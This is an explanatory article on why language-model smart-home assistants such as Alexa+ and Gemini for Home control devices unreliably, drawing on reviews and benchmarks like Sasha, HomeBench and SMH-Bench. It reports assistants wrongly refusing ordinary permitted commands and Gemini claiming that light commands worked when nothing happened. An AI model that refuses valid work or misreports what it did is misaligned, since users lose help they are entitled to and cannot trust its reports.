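# Why Language Model Agents Fail at Reliable Control of Physical Devices

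## How a spoken request becomes a device action

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests, often by operating home equipment such as lamps, thermostats, locks and ovens. Amazon released Alexa in 2014 with the Echo smart speaker, and Google Assistant and Apple's Siri are similar. Since 2025 Amazon and Google have been replacing their assistants with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both are language model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results.

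People can speak much more freely to the new assistants than to the old ones, but some simple commands have become less reliable. In a December 2025 report for The Verge, reposted by Digitpatrox as *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), Jennifer Pattison Tuohy described asking her Alexa-connected Bosch machine for a coffee. Alexa Plus replied that it couldn't do that. Since the upgrade, it had failed to run her coffee routine reliably and had given a different reason almost every time.

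The same assistant can handle requests that seem much harder. Tuohy could say "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", and Alexa Plus would lower the lights and turn up the thermostat. She named it her smart home software pick of the year. But she found both new assistants inconsistent at basic functions such as controlling lights, setting timers, playing music and running stored routines, though she had only seen Google's version in demonstrations. Many users on online forums had the same complaint. Dhruv Jain, who studies these systems at the University of Michigan, told her his research also suggested that people enjoy talking to the newer assistants but that these are less reliable than the ones they replaced.

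### What the software knows about a home

An assistant works from a record of the home that lists each room and the name and type of every device in it. Each device has attributes, which are values that software can read, such as brightness or target temperature. The current values make up the device state. Each device also accepts certain commands, such as "on", "off" or "lock".

A routine, also called an automation, is a stored set of device actions that runs on request, at a set time or when some event occurs. Tuohy's coffee was a routine that she started by voice. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), reviewer Daniel Wroclawski asked for a routine that would turn on his backyard lights if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night. Alexa+ built it from his spoken description and filled in the hours as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

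Manufacturers used to describe their devices differently, so an assistant needed a separate connection for each brand. Matter, an industry standard first released in 2022, gives devices a common description. It sorts a device's functions into groups called clusters, each with its own attributes and commands. A dimmable bulb, for instance, has an on/off cluster with one attribute for whether the bulb is lit and commands for on, off and toggle. It also has a level cluster, which stores brightness as a number up to 254. If someone asks for 40%, software has to convert that to roughly 102 before the bulb can use it. Software can also read an attribute's current value, or subscribe to it and receive changes as they happen.

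The Matter standard defines how software and devices communicate, but not what a family calls its lamps or what someone means by "the kitchen". Many working devices also predate the standard and still depend on their manufacturer's online service.

### Two ways to control a device

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, described the older assistants to Tuohy as "template matchers". The program looks for a keyword and interprets the words that follow according to a template, so it treats the words after "play radio" as the name of a station. A template for lighting might be "turn [on or off] the [device name]". The program fills in the two slots, finds the matching device and sends a command that a programmer wrote in advance. The label simplifies a little, since commercial assistants also used statistical models to pick the template and locate the slots, but the set of possible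 actions was fixed beforehand.

With this design, the speaker has to adapt to the system. The old Alexa nearly always turned on the lights for Tuohy if she used the exact name. Wroclawski had to say "turn on the kitchen sink light", because "the light over the sink" did not work. When a request matched no template, the old Alexa usually said that it didn't know how to help. That reply frustrated Consumer Reports' reviewer and his five-year-old son, but it made clear that nothing had happened.

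In the newer design, a language model receives the sentence along with instructions, some information about the home and a list of tools it may use. To act, it generates a tool call, which is a structured instruction for other software to execute, such as "set lamp 3 to 40%". The software runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses to generate another call, a question or a reply. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) described this alternation of reasoning, acting and reading results, and the pattern has kept that name.

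To handle Tuohy's "dimmer in here and warmer", an agent built this way would first work out which room "here" is, then read the current brightness and target temperature. It would choose a lower brightness and a higher temperature, write two tool calls, read the results and answer her. Nobody would have to write a template for that sentence. One of the tests in *ReAct* was a text game set in a simulated house, where the program had to find objects and use appliances. After every action, the game returned a line describing what had happened. Real homes give less feedback, which limits the information an agent has for choosing its next step.

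The loop makes a much wider range of requests possible. In one example from Google's *Gemini for Home* announcement, someone upstairs says they are about to cook and would like the lights on by the stove, and the assistant should work out that they mean the kitchen downstairs. Google also gives the example "turn off the lights everywhere except my bedroom", which does not fit a two-slot template. When Wroclawski remarked that it was really damp in the bathroom, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. Riedl thinks the companies have a still larger goal, which he calls the chaining of services, where the assistant would compose the steps and conditions of a task on the fly, across several products.

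The drawback is that the model now has to write the calls that a programmer used to write. Riedl told Tuohy that the model must get the syntax of each call exactly right and keep all of it in memory. He considered this another source of mistakes, in addition to the randomness in how models produce text.

Most products combine the two designs. Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a smart home, lets its command-matching agent, Assist, work alongside a language model. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes how the two share recent commands. If Assist handles "Add milk to my shopping list" and the person then says only "Add rice", the language model can use the earlier command to work out where the rice should go. Google also runs two systems, a tightly constrained one for ordinary commands and the more powerful Gemini Live for open conversation.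 Anish Kattukaran, who heads the product, told Tuohy that he eventually wants Gemini Live to run everything. Amazon also divides the work among several models. Tuohy blames these mixtures for some of the inconsistency in people's homes, which is plausible because users cannot easily tell which system handled a request.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone walks out of a lit kitchen and says, "Hey Google, turn off the kitchen." Seven things have to go right.

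The first step is speech recognition. The speaker detects the wake phrase, records until the person seems to have finished, and converts the sound to text. It can cut people off, mishear them over noise, or mistake household chatter for a command. Google worked on all of these problems during 2026. Its April release notes describe judging when a request has ended partly by how fast the person talks (Google, 2026). *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* describes a September improvement (Oberoi, 2026). *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* describes an October fix for a bug that made Gemini complain it had misunderstood commands nobody had given (Schenck, 2026).

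The assistant must next interpret the request. "Turn off the kitchen" contains an action and a room but no device. It could mean the lights or everything in the room with a smart plug, including the coffee machine. The assistant can choose a reasonable interpretation that isn't what the speaker meant. On 2 March 2026, Google's notes announced that the phrase "now only affects lights". Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* (2026) reported that general commands like this one would no longer reach every device in the room, and that Kattukaran credited that month's changes to feedback from early users.

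Device lookup turns "the kitchen lights" into a list of particular devices, which can be too short or too long. Google's assistant could miss a lamp named "Table Glow" when asked to "turn on the lights", because the name lacked the word "light". According to Google's March notes, the assistant now uses the manufacturer's data to identify the type of device. The notes also describe two fixes for lists that were too long: general requests for a room no longer include devices assigned to no room, and "turn off all lights" now applies only to the current home for people who have more than one. For weeks, Alexa+ failed to recognise a motorised kitchen curtain that Wroclawski had already added to the app, while Siri, which he called much dumber, operated it flawlessly.

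Then the model writes the tool call, here the equivalent of "off" for each lamp on the list. It may choose the wrong tool, get an identifier wrong or leave out a required value. It may also write no call and tell the person that the request is impossible. In notes for 27 May, Google (2026) reported fewer instances of Gemini mistakenly claiming that it could not control lights, a fault that seems similar to the one with Tuohy's coffee machine.

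The command now has to cross a network. Often it travels from the assistant company's servers to the lamp maker's servers and then back to the house, and any link can drop or delay it. An expired connection between the two accounts can make a working lamp appear offline, and since April Google's app has prompted people to renew it. A hub inside the home can shorten the trip. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* that Google improved this kind of local control for Matter devices in October, and that compatible products, including Philips Hue lights, should now respond faster and more reliably.

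The lamp receives the "off" command and turns off. If somebody has cut its power at the wall switch, it can't receive commands, so a later "on" will fail too.

Finally, the model reads the result and tells the person what happened. This spoken reply can be wrong even when the result is clear.

If each of the seven stages worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request would succeed about 93% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The older assistants had to get through nearly the same stages, and microphones, networks and lamps did not become less dependable when Amazon and Google changed the software in the middle. That change mostly affected how the assistant interprets requests, writes commands and words its replies. Most of these failures look the same to the user, who sees only that the light stayed on.

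### Why control differs from conversation

A tool call sent to a device takes effect before anyone can review it, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. Someone who reads a poor paragraph and asks for another loses only a few seconds. Gemini for Home gained the ability to preheat an oven by voice in March 2026, and a mistaken call could heat the oven before anyone reads the transcript.

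One person's spoken request can also affect everyone else in the home. Someone who says "turn off the kitchen" from the hallway may leave another person in the dark with a pan of hot oil. The choice of assistant also affects everyone, since Google makes Gemini for Home available to the whole household as soon as it switches.

Some device actions can't be undone. Turning a lamp back on largely reverses the mistake of turning it off, but relocking a door doesn't remove someone who came in while it was open, and brewing coffee can't be reversed at all. A language model may produce the call that unlocks a door in exactly the same form as the call that dims a lamp, so another part of the design has to account for the difference in consequences.

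### Where the products stand in late 2026

Both assistants are now mass products. Amazon (2026) announced in October that hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa experiences and talk to Alexa two to three times more than before. Its latest Echo Dot speaker has a built-in smart home hub that connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats. Prime members get Alexa+ at no extra charge (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*), and others can pay $19.99 a month. Google opened early access to Gemini for Home in October 2025 and by late May 2026 had extended it to nearly all existing users in 19 countries, with basic device control free.

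These facts describe reach rather than performance. Amazon's numbers measure use, and people may well talk more to an assistant because they enjoy it or because they have to repeat their requests. The evidence on performance is mainly reviews, most of which describe use in the reviewer's own home, and they disagree.

Some assessments are favourable. Wroclawski, who has more than 70 connected devices, thought Alexa+ was a big step forward for controlling a home and paused his plan to move everything to another system, though he still found the controls in the Alexa app buggy. Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, preferred Gemini for its price and the range of devices it works with, but her buying guide reports no original tests.

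Other testers were also annoyed. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?*, an undated test, found that around a quarter of requests to turn on the lights did nothing, though Gemini often reported that they had worked. A request to set the lights to white once produced a long answer about white people. In June 2026, James Pero reviewed Google's new $100 speaker in *Google Home Speaker Review*, subtitled "A Faster Way of Being Frustrated". He rarely had to repeat himself and got responses much sooner than on his old Nest Mini, but he still found Gemini for Home disappointing. In November, the German writer Martin Thalberg gave up on Alexa+ after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he complained that Amazon had made Alexa smarter but spoiled exactly the part that used to work.

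Some of this disagreement probably comes from what each person wanted. Thalberg had used Alexa for years for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio, and he suspects that many people bought it as a remote control. Someone who uses it that way gains little from being able to phrase requests more loosely, and notices every failure. The old Alexa couldn't understand Wroclawski's child, and he had found it tedious to program his routines by hand. He benefited from the change every day, and that outweighed an occasional glitch.

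Reports on Google's assistant have become more encouraging since the summer. In August, ChannelNews' *Google's Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* reported complaints that an update had not fixed long-standing problems. On 12 November, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) still described simple jobs such as turning off the bedroom lights as "recurring headaches". Less than two weeks later, Keverenge (2026) wrote in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* that the transition was taking a more positive turn and that some users were warming to the assistant, mainly because it answered sooner. Google had by then finished rolling out faster handling of common commands and was fixing bugs in follow-up requests.

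Google's notes for spring 2026 give figures for some speed gains but none for failures, so it is hard to tell how often a plain command now fails. Google also warns that Gemini helps write the notes and that they may need correcting. Still, the long run of fixes to lights, timers and routines confirms that the complaints were about real faults. Whether a household can return to the old assistant depends on the company. Thalberg could switch Alexa+ off, but according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a home that has moved to Gemini for Home uses it on every compatible device from then on, and Google provides no way to return to Google Assistant.

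## Working out what the person wants

"Turn on the kitchen light" specifies an action, a room and a type of device, so an agent has nothing to work out if the kitchen has only one light. People often give less detail or ask for something the home can't do, and the best response depends on which detail or capability is missing.

### Four kinds of difficult request

An unclear reference mentions a device without identifying which one, as in "turn off that light". The agent may be able to work out which light the person means if only one in the room is on, or if the person mentioned a lamp a moment ago. If two lamps still fit, the agent should ask about them by name: "The desk lamp or the floor lamp?"

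When a request is missing a value, the device is clear but the setting isn't. For example, someone who says "make it warmer" hasn't given a temperature. The agent can read the current target, raise it by a degree or so and say the new temperature so the person can correct it. Some values have no sensible default. "Use the oven to heat up my lunch" leaves out the time, and the agent should ask for it because a wrong guess could ruin the food.

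A vague goal, such as "make it cosy", describes the result the person wants but doesn't mention a device. Many responses would be fine. The agent should use what it knows about the person's habits, change a few relevant devices in ways that are easy to reverse, and say what it changed.

An impossible request needs a device or function that the home doesn't have, for example "start the vacuum" when there is no robot vacuum. The agent should change nothing and say what is missing. The request may be worded clearly, so an agent that looks only for vague language will miss it.

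Everyday requests can be unclear in more than one way. In "Turn that down a bit", "that" could mean the music, the lights or the heating, and "a bit" gives no exact value.

### Why people leave things out

Psychologists who study conversation would not call such requests careless. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how two people make sure they have understood each other, a process called grounding. The speaker says something, and the listener shows they have understood by nodding, saying "uh huh" or giving a reply that makes sense. They stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On this account, Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara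 showed she had understood it.

People also share the work of making themselves understood. According to Clark and Brennan, speakers and listeners try to minimise their combined effort, so speakers don't polish every sentence in advance. A speaker who is short of time, or unsure what the listener knows, often finds it easier to offer an imperfect phrase and let the listener help. One person describing an abstract figure to a partner said "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone, which invited the partner to object.

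*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) explains how people settle what a phrase refers to. The speaker offers a simple noun phrase, and the speaker and listener repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. Usually the listener accepts by letting the conversation go on. "That light" works as an opening offer between people because a listener who can't tell which light the speaker means will say so or look puzzled.

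Computers have tended to be worse partners. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, argued that many errors happen because the person and the system lack the evidence they need for grounding. In her example, a man tried to copy two files into a folder called "public". Each time, the computer returned only a prompt, which suggested that the copy had worked. He had forgotten to create the folder, and he found out only later that the computer had written both files to a single file named "public", with the second replacing the first.

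Older voice assistants understood little, but when a sentence matched no template, they usually told the user. A language model agent can nearly always find some interpretation. If it picks the wrong lamp in another room and answers "Done", the user has no sign that it misunderstood.

People want more evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. In another of Brennan's examples, someone who hates being stood up will want firm evidence that a friend is coming to lunch, while someone who plans to be at the restaurant anyway needs less. By the same reasoning, an agent can act on a probable guess about a lamp but should have more evidence before it heats an oven.

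### Vague goals in the Sasha study

Grounding explains why people will keep making incomplete requests however good the software gets. In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how well language models fill the gaps in household goals. They based their commands on routines that people had installed through IFTTT, a service for linking devices with simple rules, because installing a routine suggests that someone wanted something an assistant couldn't do unaided. They wrote 40 commands, including "make it less stuffy" and "help me lower my power bill". Half called for immediate action and half for a new routine.

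The researchers tried each command in three simulated homes with the same rooms and sensors. The first home had only lights, the second added climate control and entertainment, and the third also had security devices, a robot vacuum and other appliances. The model received a list of the rooms, devices and settings, and either wrote a plan or rejected the request. Twenty people then rated the plans from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Five of them rated each plan and gave written reasons, for a total of 600 ratings.

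About 47% of the plans earned above-average ratings with little disagreement. In the home with only lights, GPT-4 answered "help me lower my power bill" with a routine to turn off the lights in any room where nobody had moved for 15 minutes. Raters disagreed about another 40%. When the command was "let the guest in" and the home had no smart lock, GPT-4 turned on the light in the entry. One rater was satisfied because the light was the most useful device available. Another was very unsatisfied and wanted the home to say that it couldn't let the guest in.

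The researchers sorted the complaints into seven kinds of failure. Five concerned devices: using an irrelevant device when no suitable one existed, overlooking a suitable one, adding extra ones, inventing a device, and choosing a poor setting. The other two, choosing a poor sensor and setting an illogical trigger value, affected only routines.

Raters were harshest when GPT-4 planned an action in a home that had no device relevant to the request. King and colleagues call this a false positive. For example, when asked to stop cleaning after sunset in a home without a robot vacuum, GPT-4 proposed sending the command to the smart speaker, and one rater objected that "Speakers do not clean." GPT-4 produced false positives about 16% of the time and, at its least random setting, never rejected a request that the home could meet. It produced fewer false positives in the better-equipped homes but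 tended to include more devices than necessary, such as both the television and the speaker when either was enough.

The Sasha system was an attempt to fix this. It splits the job into steps, first checking whether any device in the home is relevant. If none is, Sasha says so and invites the person to explain. Otherwise, the model selects devices, writes a plan, carries it out and describes the result so that the person can comment. With GPT-4, the check cut false positives by 15 percentage points, to about 1%, but raised wrongful rejections from zero to about 4%. It worked best when the prompt listed only device names, without their settings. This is a good tradeoff for most homes, and the check is simple for a builder to copy. The device selection step raised a score for the relevance of the chosen devices by only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the model probably still added extra devices.

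Seven people then tried Sasha in a test home set up in a laboratory. They gave 198 commands in their own words and needed about three to reach each goal. They averaged 0.27 corrections per command, and Sasha rejected about 6% of commands. Some of its guesses impressed them. When one participant said that his parents were coming to visit, Sasha set warm lights, played jazz, made coffee, opened the curtains and started the cleaning robot. He said it seemed to have "thought of everything in one command".

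Sasha made other guesses without information it needed. One participant said that a friend had thrown up in the kitchen, and Sasha sent the cleaning robot, which in a real home would have spread the mess. When people said they were leaving, Sasha left the robot running. One of them wanted everything off in case something went wrong, while another thought this was the right time for chores. Sasha could not have worked out which preference a person had by reasoning about the devices alone.

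In the most awkward exchange, a participant asked Sasha for a cooler tone on the reading lamp and got deep blue. She said that was too cool and got deep red, and her next correction turned the lamp pink. This happened because Sasha chose new settings without using the current ones, so it had no starting point for a small change.

These results come from short sessions in a laboratory. A researcher typed the commands, so speech recognition couldn't fail, and participants were told to comment on the actions and ignore the delays. People may enjoy a surprising choice of music during a demonstration but tire of it after a month at home.

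*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that decides at each step whether to look something up, talk to the person or change a device. It completed 75% of 50 difficult household tasks, compared with 30% for earlier language model systems. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but current agents still choose among the same three options.

### Requests that the home cannot carry out

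Sasha's check for relevant devices dealt with impossible requests on a small scale. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested many more of them in *HomeBench*. They built 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and used GPT-3.5 to write more than 170,000 instructions. An invalid instruction names a device or function that the home lacks, for example by asking for strong mode on the air purifier in a storeroom that has none. The correct output for an invalid instruction is an error marker. Some instructions combine several operations, which may be all valid, all invalid or a mixture.

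Thirteen models took the test. Each received the devices' current states and available functions, and tried the instructions both without examples and with four worked examples. This selection gives the percentage of instructions that each model handled entirely correctly:

| Model | Valid, one device | Invalid, one device | Mixed, several devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, with examples | 79.4 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
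| GPT-4o, no examples | 46.7 | 79.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 74.3 | 87.1 | 23.4 |
| o3-mini, with examples | 83.8 | 88.4 | 38.5 |

Gemma 2, a fairly small open model from Google, handled valid commands well but almost never noticed an invalid one. GPT-4o had the opposite problem when given no examples, failing on more than half of the valid commands. An agent that refused everything would score 100% on invalid commands, so an evaluator has to consider both scores together.

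Li and colleagues found that, without examples, GPT-4o scored 0% on instructions that consisted of several invalid operations. One mistake anywhere failed the whole instruction. With partial credit GPT-4o scored 55%, and with four examples it got 62% of these instructions completely right. About a third of GPT-4o's errors involved output in the wrong format. In the example they print, the only fault in the model's call is a pair of quotation marks, which a product could correct automatically.

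In another 28% of its errors, GPT-4o refused or misjudged a valid command. When asked to set the bedroom light to 50%, it returned an error because the light was off. The complaints about Alexa+ and Gemini for Home also include the assistant saying it can't do something that it can. So a builder who makes an agent more cautious about impossible requests should check that it still carries out valid ones.

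A high score for refusing invalid instructions can be misleading. Describing a whole home takes a lot of text, so Li and colleagues tried giving a model descriptions of only the rooms that seemed relevant to the request. For instructions about one device, the selected text lacked the necessary device state about 74% of the time. The model did worse on valid instructions but better on invalid ones, probably because a model will reject a request for any device missing from the text, whether or not the home has it.

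Training on the dataset helped more. It enabled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to beat GPT-4o given examples on every type of instruction. But the trained model still got fewer than 70% of instructions completely right when they combined several valid operations or mixed valid and invalid ones. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well detect impossible requests more often.

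### Replying at once or querying the home

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, covers more recent models and a much wider range of requests. Its 1,100 tasks fall into seven categories: control of one device, control of several, ambiguous requests, scheduled tasks, conversations over several turns, remembered preferences, and questions about the home. The researchers used GPT-5 to write the tasks, checked them in a simulator, and had people review the ones that passed. In tasks that involve changing the state of devices, an agent succeeds only if it leaves the right devices in the right state and all the others as they were.

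Thirteen models attempted the tasks in two settings. In the direct setting, the model received a full description of the home, including the current state of every device, and had to give its complete answer at once. In the querying setting, the model started with a list of rooms and devices. It then used tool calls to look up states and functions, carried out actions one by one, and received the result of each. The querying setting is closer to how an agent works in a real home.

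The 150 ambiguous tasks include complaints ("the room is too dark"), vague goals ("I am going to rest for a while") and requests with missing values, such as one to heat up lunch. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% in the direct setting and 91.3% when it could query the home. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 72.7% to 92.0%, and GPT-5.4 from 78.0% to 84.7%. Twelve of the 13 models improved, while MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 60.7% to 52.0%.

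The models had all the information about the home from the start in the direct setting, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they did better with querying. According to the paper, querying helps because it lets a model resolve its uncertainty step by step. Looking at three relevant devices instead of 135 probably also helps. Part of the gain may come from the response format, since a direct answer had to follow a strict format, while in the querying setting the model could reply to the person in ordinary language. Across all categories, more than a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures in the direct setting were failed requests or output that the software couldn't parse, while none of its listed failures in the querying setting were of these kinds.

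Querying helped less across the whole benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 76.7% to 84.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 83.5% to 85.2%, the best result of any model. GPT-5.4 fell from 80.9% to 79.6%, mainly because it did worse on scheduled tasks. More steps also create more chances for error. In one task, a person wanted a reception room to feel warm and welcoming, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. The model found four lights, made six more calls to inspect individual devices, and had adjusted only one lamp when it reached the limit of ten calls. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 75 tasks by making too many tool calls.

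Sometimes a person's request is clear, but the device needs values the request doesn't include. One request was to start heating a particular water heater. The model found the right heater and the right command but left out the water quantity and temperature the command required, so the simulator rejected the call. A person at the heater's control panel might never think about those values, but the agent has to read them from the device, use a stored default or ask.

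*SMH-Bench* also counts how often four of the models made the wrong choice between acting and asking. These are the numbers of failed tasks out of 1,100, all in the direct setting:

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to err by guessing, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to err by asking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made both mistakes about equally often. Switching models may therefore make an assistant guess more or ask more questions, even if the builder changes nothing else.

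However, whether a model "should have asked" depends on the benchmark's rules. Its instructions tell the model to act if the context leaves only one executable answer and to ask if several interpretations are reasonable. In their example, a person says that the living room is a little hot, and the correct reply is to ask whether to adjust the fan or the air conditioner. Many people would rather the assistant turned on the fan. The scores measure how well models follow a sensible policy, but the test didn't include the people who would have to answer the questions.

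### What changes in a larger home

The small homes in *SMH-Bench* have five or six devices on average, the medium homes have 35, and the large home has 135 devices in 31 rooms. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average success rate fell from 88.9% in small homes to 76.8% in the large one when it answered directly, and from 90.2% to 78.6% when it could query. The success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that a household could run on its own computer, fell from 59.8% to 33.6% when it answered directly, and from 70.0% to 53.2% when it could query.

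On plain commands for one device, the strongest models did almost as well in the large home as in small ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.0% of these commands in small homes and 93.3% in the large one, both when answering directly and with querying. Some weaker models dropped much more. When answering directly, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 82.7% to 60.0% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 89.3% to 73.3%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled with requests that involve several devices, such as turning on the fans and air conditioners in every room above 60% humidity except the hallway. Its success rate on these requests fell from 95.2% to 74.0% with querying. The difficulty seems to be deciding which devices the request covers, and this gets harder as the list of devices grows.

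Models that answered directly did worse on ambiguous requests in the large home than in small homes, but querying made up much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 76.0% of these requests directly in small homes and 50.0% in the large home. With querying, it scored 93.3% in both. Only 30 of the ambiguous tasks are set in the large home, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points. All the large-home tasks also use the same house, so an oddity in its layout or device names could affect every one. The general decline appears for all 13 models, so it is believable, but another house of the same size might give rather different figures.

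These results favour looking up a few candidate devices over describing the whole home in the prompt. They also suggest giving lamps distinct names and assigning every device to a room. Evaluators should test homes of several sizes, because a demonstration with six devices is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in a house with a hundred.

### Guessing, querying, asking and remembering

An agent can fill a gap by guessing from context, querying the home, asking the person or using a remembered preference. Guessing is better than asking when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, is less than the inconvenience of a question. Suppose, for illustration, that a guess is right nine times in ten and a mistake takes ten seconds to fix. Guessing then loses the person one second on average, which is less time than almost any spoken question takes. If the guess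 is right only half the time, the average loss rises to five seconds, and a short question may be better. A ruined meal or an unlocked door is far worse than a ten-second delay, so the agent should ask even when it is fairly sure. Because the harm from a mistake varies so much, no single rule about when to ask suits every device, and an agent has no reliable way to know its own chance of being wrong.

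Guessing is quick and spares the person any effort, and the Sasha participants often liked the results. It works best when the interpretation is narrow. In March 2026, for example, Google fixed "turn off the kitchen" so that it applies only to lights. Someone who also wants the coffee machine off can say so in a second sentence, whereas a broader interpretation could cut the power to something another person is using. A fixed rule like this is also predictable, so people can learn it. Google's fixes for unassigned devices and second homes narrowed the choice similarly.

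Small steps also help when a request leaves out a value. In May, Google promised more consistent results for adjustments such as "a little warmer", and in June it added "lower it a tad" for volume. Neither note gives the size of a step, but the size matters less if the agent starts from the current value and the person can say "a bit more".

An agent should query the home before asking the person a question whenever the home already contains the answer, since a query only takes the person's time. If someone says "turn off that light" and one light is on, the agent has no reason to ask which light they mean. In a similar case from the field, the manufacturer's data already identified "Table Glow" as a lamp. But an agent can't learn from device states what a person means by "cosy", or whether they would like the fan or the air conditioner.

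When only the person can settle a question, the agent should ask. A clarifying question differs from a confirmation, where the agent has already chosen an action and only asks for approval. The rules that *SMH-Bench* uses to judge clarifying questions make a decent checklist for builders. A question should target one missing piece of information, such as the device, the action or the time. It should fit what the person has said and what the home contains, and it shouldn't ask for anything the agent already knows. For example, "The fan or the air conditioner?" passes, but "What do you want to do?" is too broad.

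Google seems to be adjusting how often Gemini asks questions by trial and error. In April 2026, Google said that Gemini had become better at telling a new command from a follow-up, which would reduce unnecessary questions. In November, Keverenge reported that Gemini can now ask a follow-up question when several devices match a request, where it might previously have guessed. The same update was also meant to reduce unhelpful refusals. The two changes to Gemini's questions are compatible, because it can skip a question when the context supplies the answer and still ask when it doesn't. Google has published no figures on how often Gemini asks or how often it picks the wrong device, so outsiders can't tell whether the balance between asking and guessing has improved.

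Remembered preferences help most when a goal is vague, because people want different things from the same words. One task in *SMH-Bench* consists of the sentence "Time to sleep" and a stored note about how the person likes a climate device set at bedtime. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 86% of the memory tasks when it could query the home and 88% when it couldn't. GPT-5.4 completed 74% and 75%, respectively. Querying made little difference here, presumably because the answers were in the stored notes rather than the devices.

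An assistant's memory can be short-term or long-term. In July 2026, Android Authority reported that Gemini for Home would now keep the context of a conversation for 15 minutes, so that people no longer had to repeat it in follow-up commands. That should help with unclear references such as "turn it off again". Gemini can also use facts that people have chosen to save. According to Google's May notes, someone who has saved the nanny's name can ask when the nanny came home, and Gemini will search the camera history for her face. The notes describe this only for questions about camera history. Knowing how each family member likes the living room would require much more.

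Unlike fresh guesses, stored preferences become outdated, and in a shared home they may belong to somebody else. King and colleagues add that the right response changes with the situation, since "get the house ready for my friends" means different things at noon and at 9 p.m. An agent that applies a preference should therefore tell the person what it did, as it would after a guess, and let them change it.

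Builders can look in their logs for signs that an agent asks or guesses too much. When it asks too much, its questions have answers it could have looked up, and people start to repeat the original command, spell out every detail or use the switch instead. When it guesses too much, people correct it with phrases such as "no, the other one" or reverse its action by hand within a minute. Logs won't reveal a wrong guess that someone noticed but put up with. Evaluators can test for both problems by giving the agent the same command in two versions of a home. "Turn off that light" should produce an action if one lamp is on, and a question if three are on and nobody has mentioned any of them. An agent that responds the same way both times isn't using what it can find out about the home.

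## Knowing what state the home is in

When an agent checks the state of a home, it usually reads a record rather than querying the devices directly. The platform, the software that connects the agent to the devices, keeps this record and updates it as messages arrive. If the record is wrong, an agent can understand "turn off that light" correctly and still pick a lamp that has been off for an hour.

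### Commanded, reported and actual state

The commanded state of a device is the last setting a person or program requested through the platform. The reported state is the state stored in the platform's record. The actual state is what the device is physically doing. Someone in the room can see the actual state, but the agent can read only what the platform has stored.

This invented timeline covers one lamp over an evening. The lamp takes three seconds to fade to each new brightness and comes back on at full brightness after a power cut.

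| Time | Event | Commanded | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00:00 | The agent sends "set to 40%" | 40% | 40% | Starting to brighten |
| 19:00:03 | The fade ends | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 19:30:00 | Someone turns off the wall switch | 40% | 40% | Off |
| 19:32:00 | The platform gives up waiting for a message from the lamp | 40% | Offline | Off |
| 19:45:00 | Someone turns the wall switch back on | 40% | Offline | 100% |
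| 19:45:20 | The lamp rejoins the network | 40% | 100% | 100% |

If a person sitting in the dark asked at 19:31 whether the lamp was on, the agent would answer "Yes, at 40%". If the person then said "make it a bit brighter", the agent would calculate a new level of 50% and send the command to a lamp with no power. Just after 19:45, the agent would say the lamp was offline when it was brightly lit.

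The older assistants used the same kind of record but depended on it less. A template that turns "lamp off" into an off command works regardless of what the record contains. An agent needs the current values to interpret "that light" or "a bit warmer", so an error in the record can make it choose the wrong device or setting.

### How the record goes wrong

People operate devices without going through the platform. A connected thermostat can send an update when someone turns its dial, but a lamp can't send anything once a wall switch has cut its power.

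Devices also drop off the network. Short gaps are common, so a platform typically waits before marking a device as offline. Until then, the record keeps the last value the device reported.

Some platforms record the new setting as soon as they send the command, without waiting for the device to confirm it. This makes an app feel quick, and it is unavoidable with equipment that cannot reply, such as an air conditioner that takes infrared signals from a smart remote. The reported state is then just a copy of the commanded state, so an agent that reads it to check its work will always conclude that the command succeeded.

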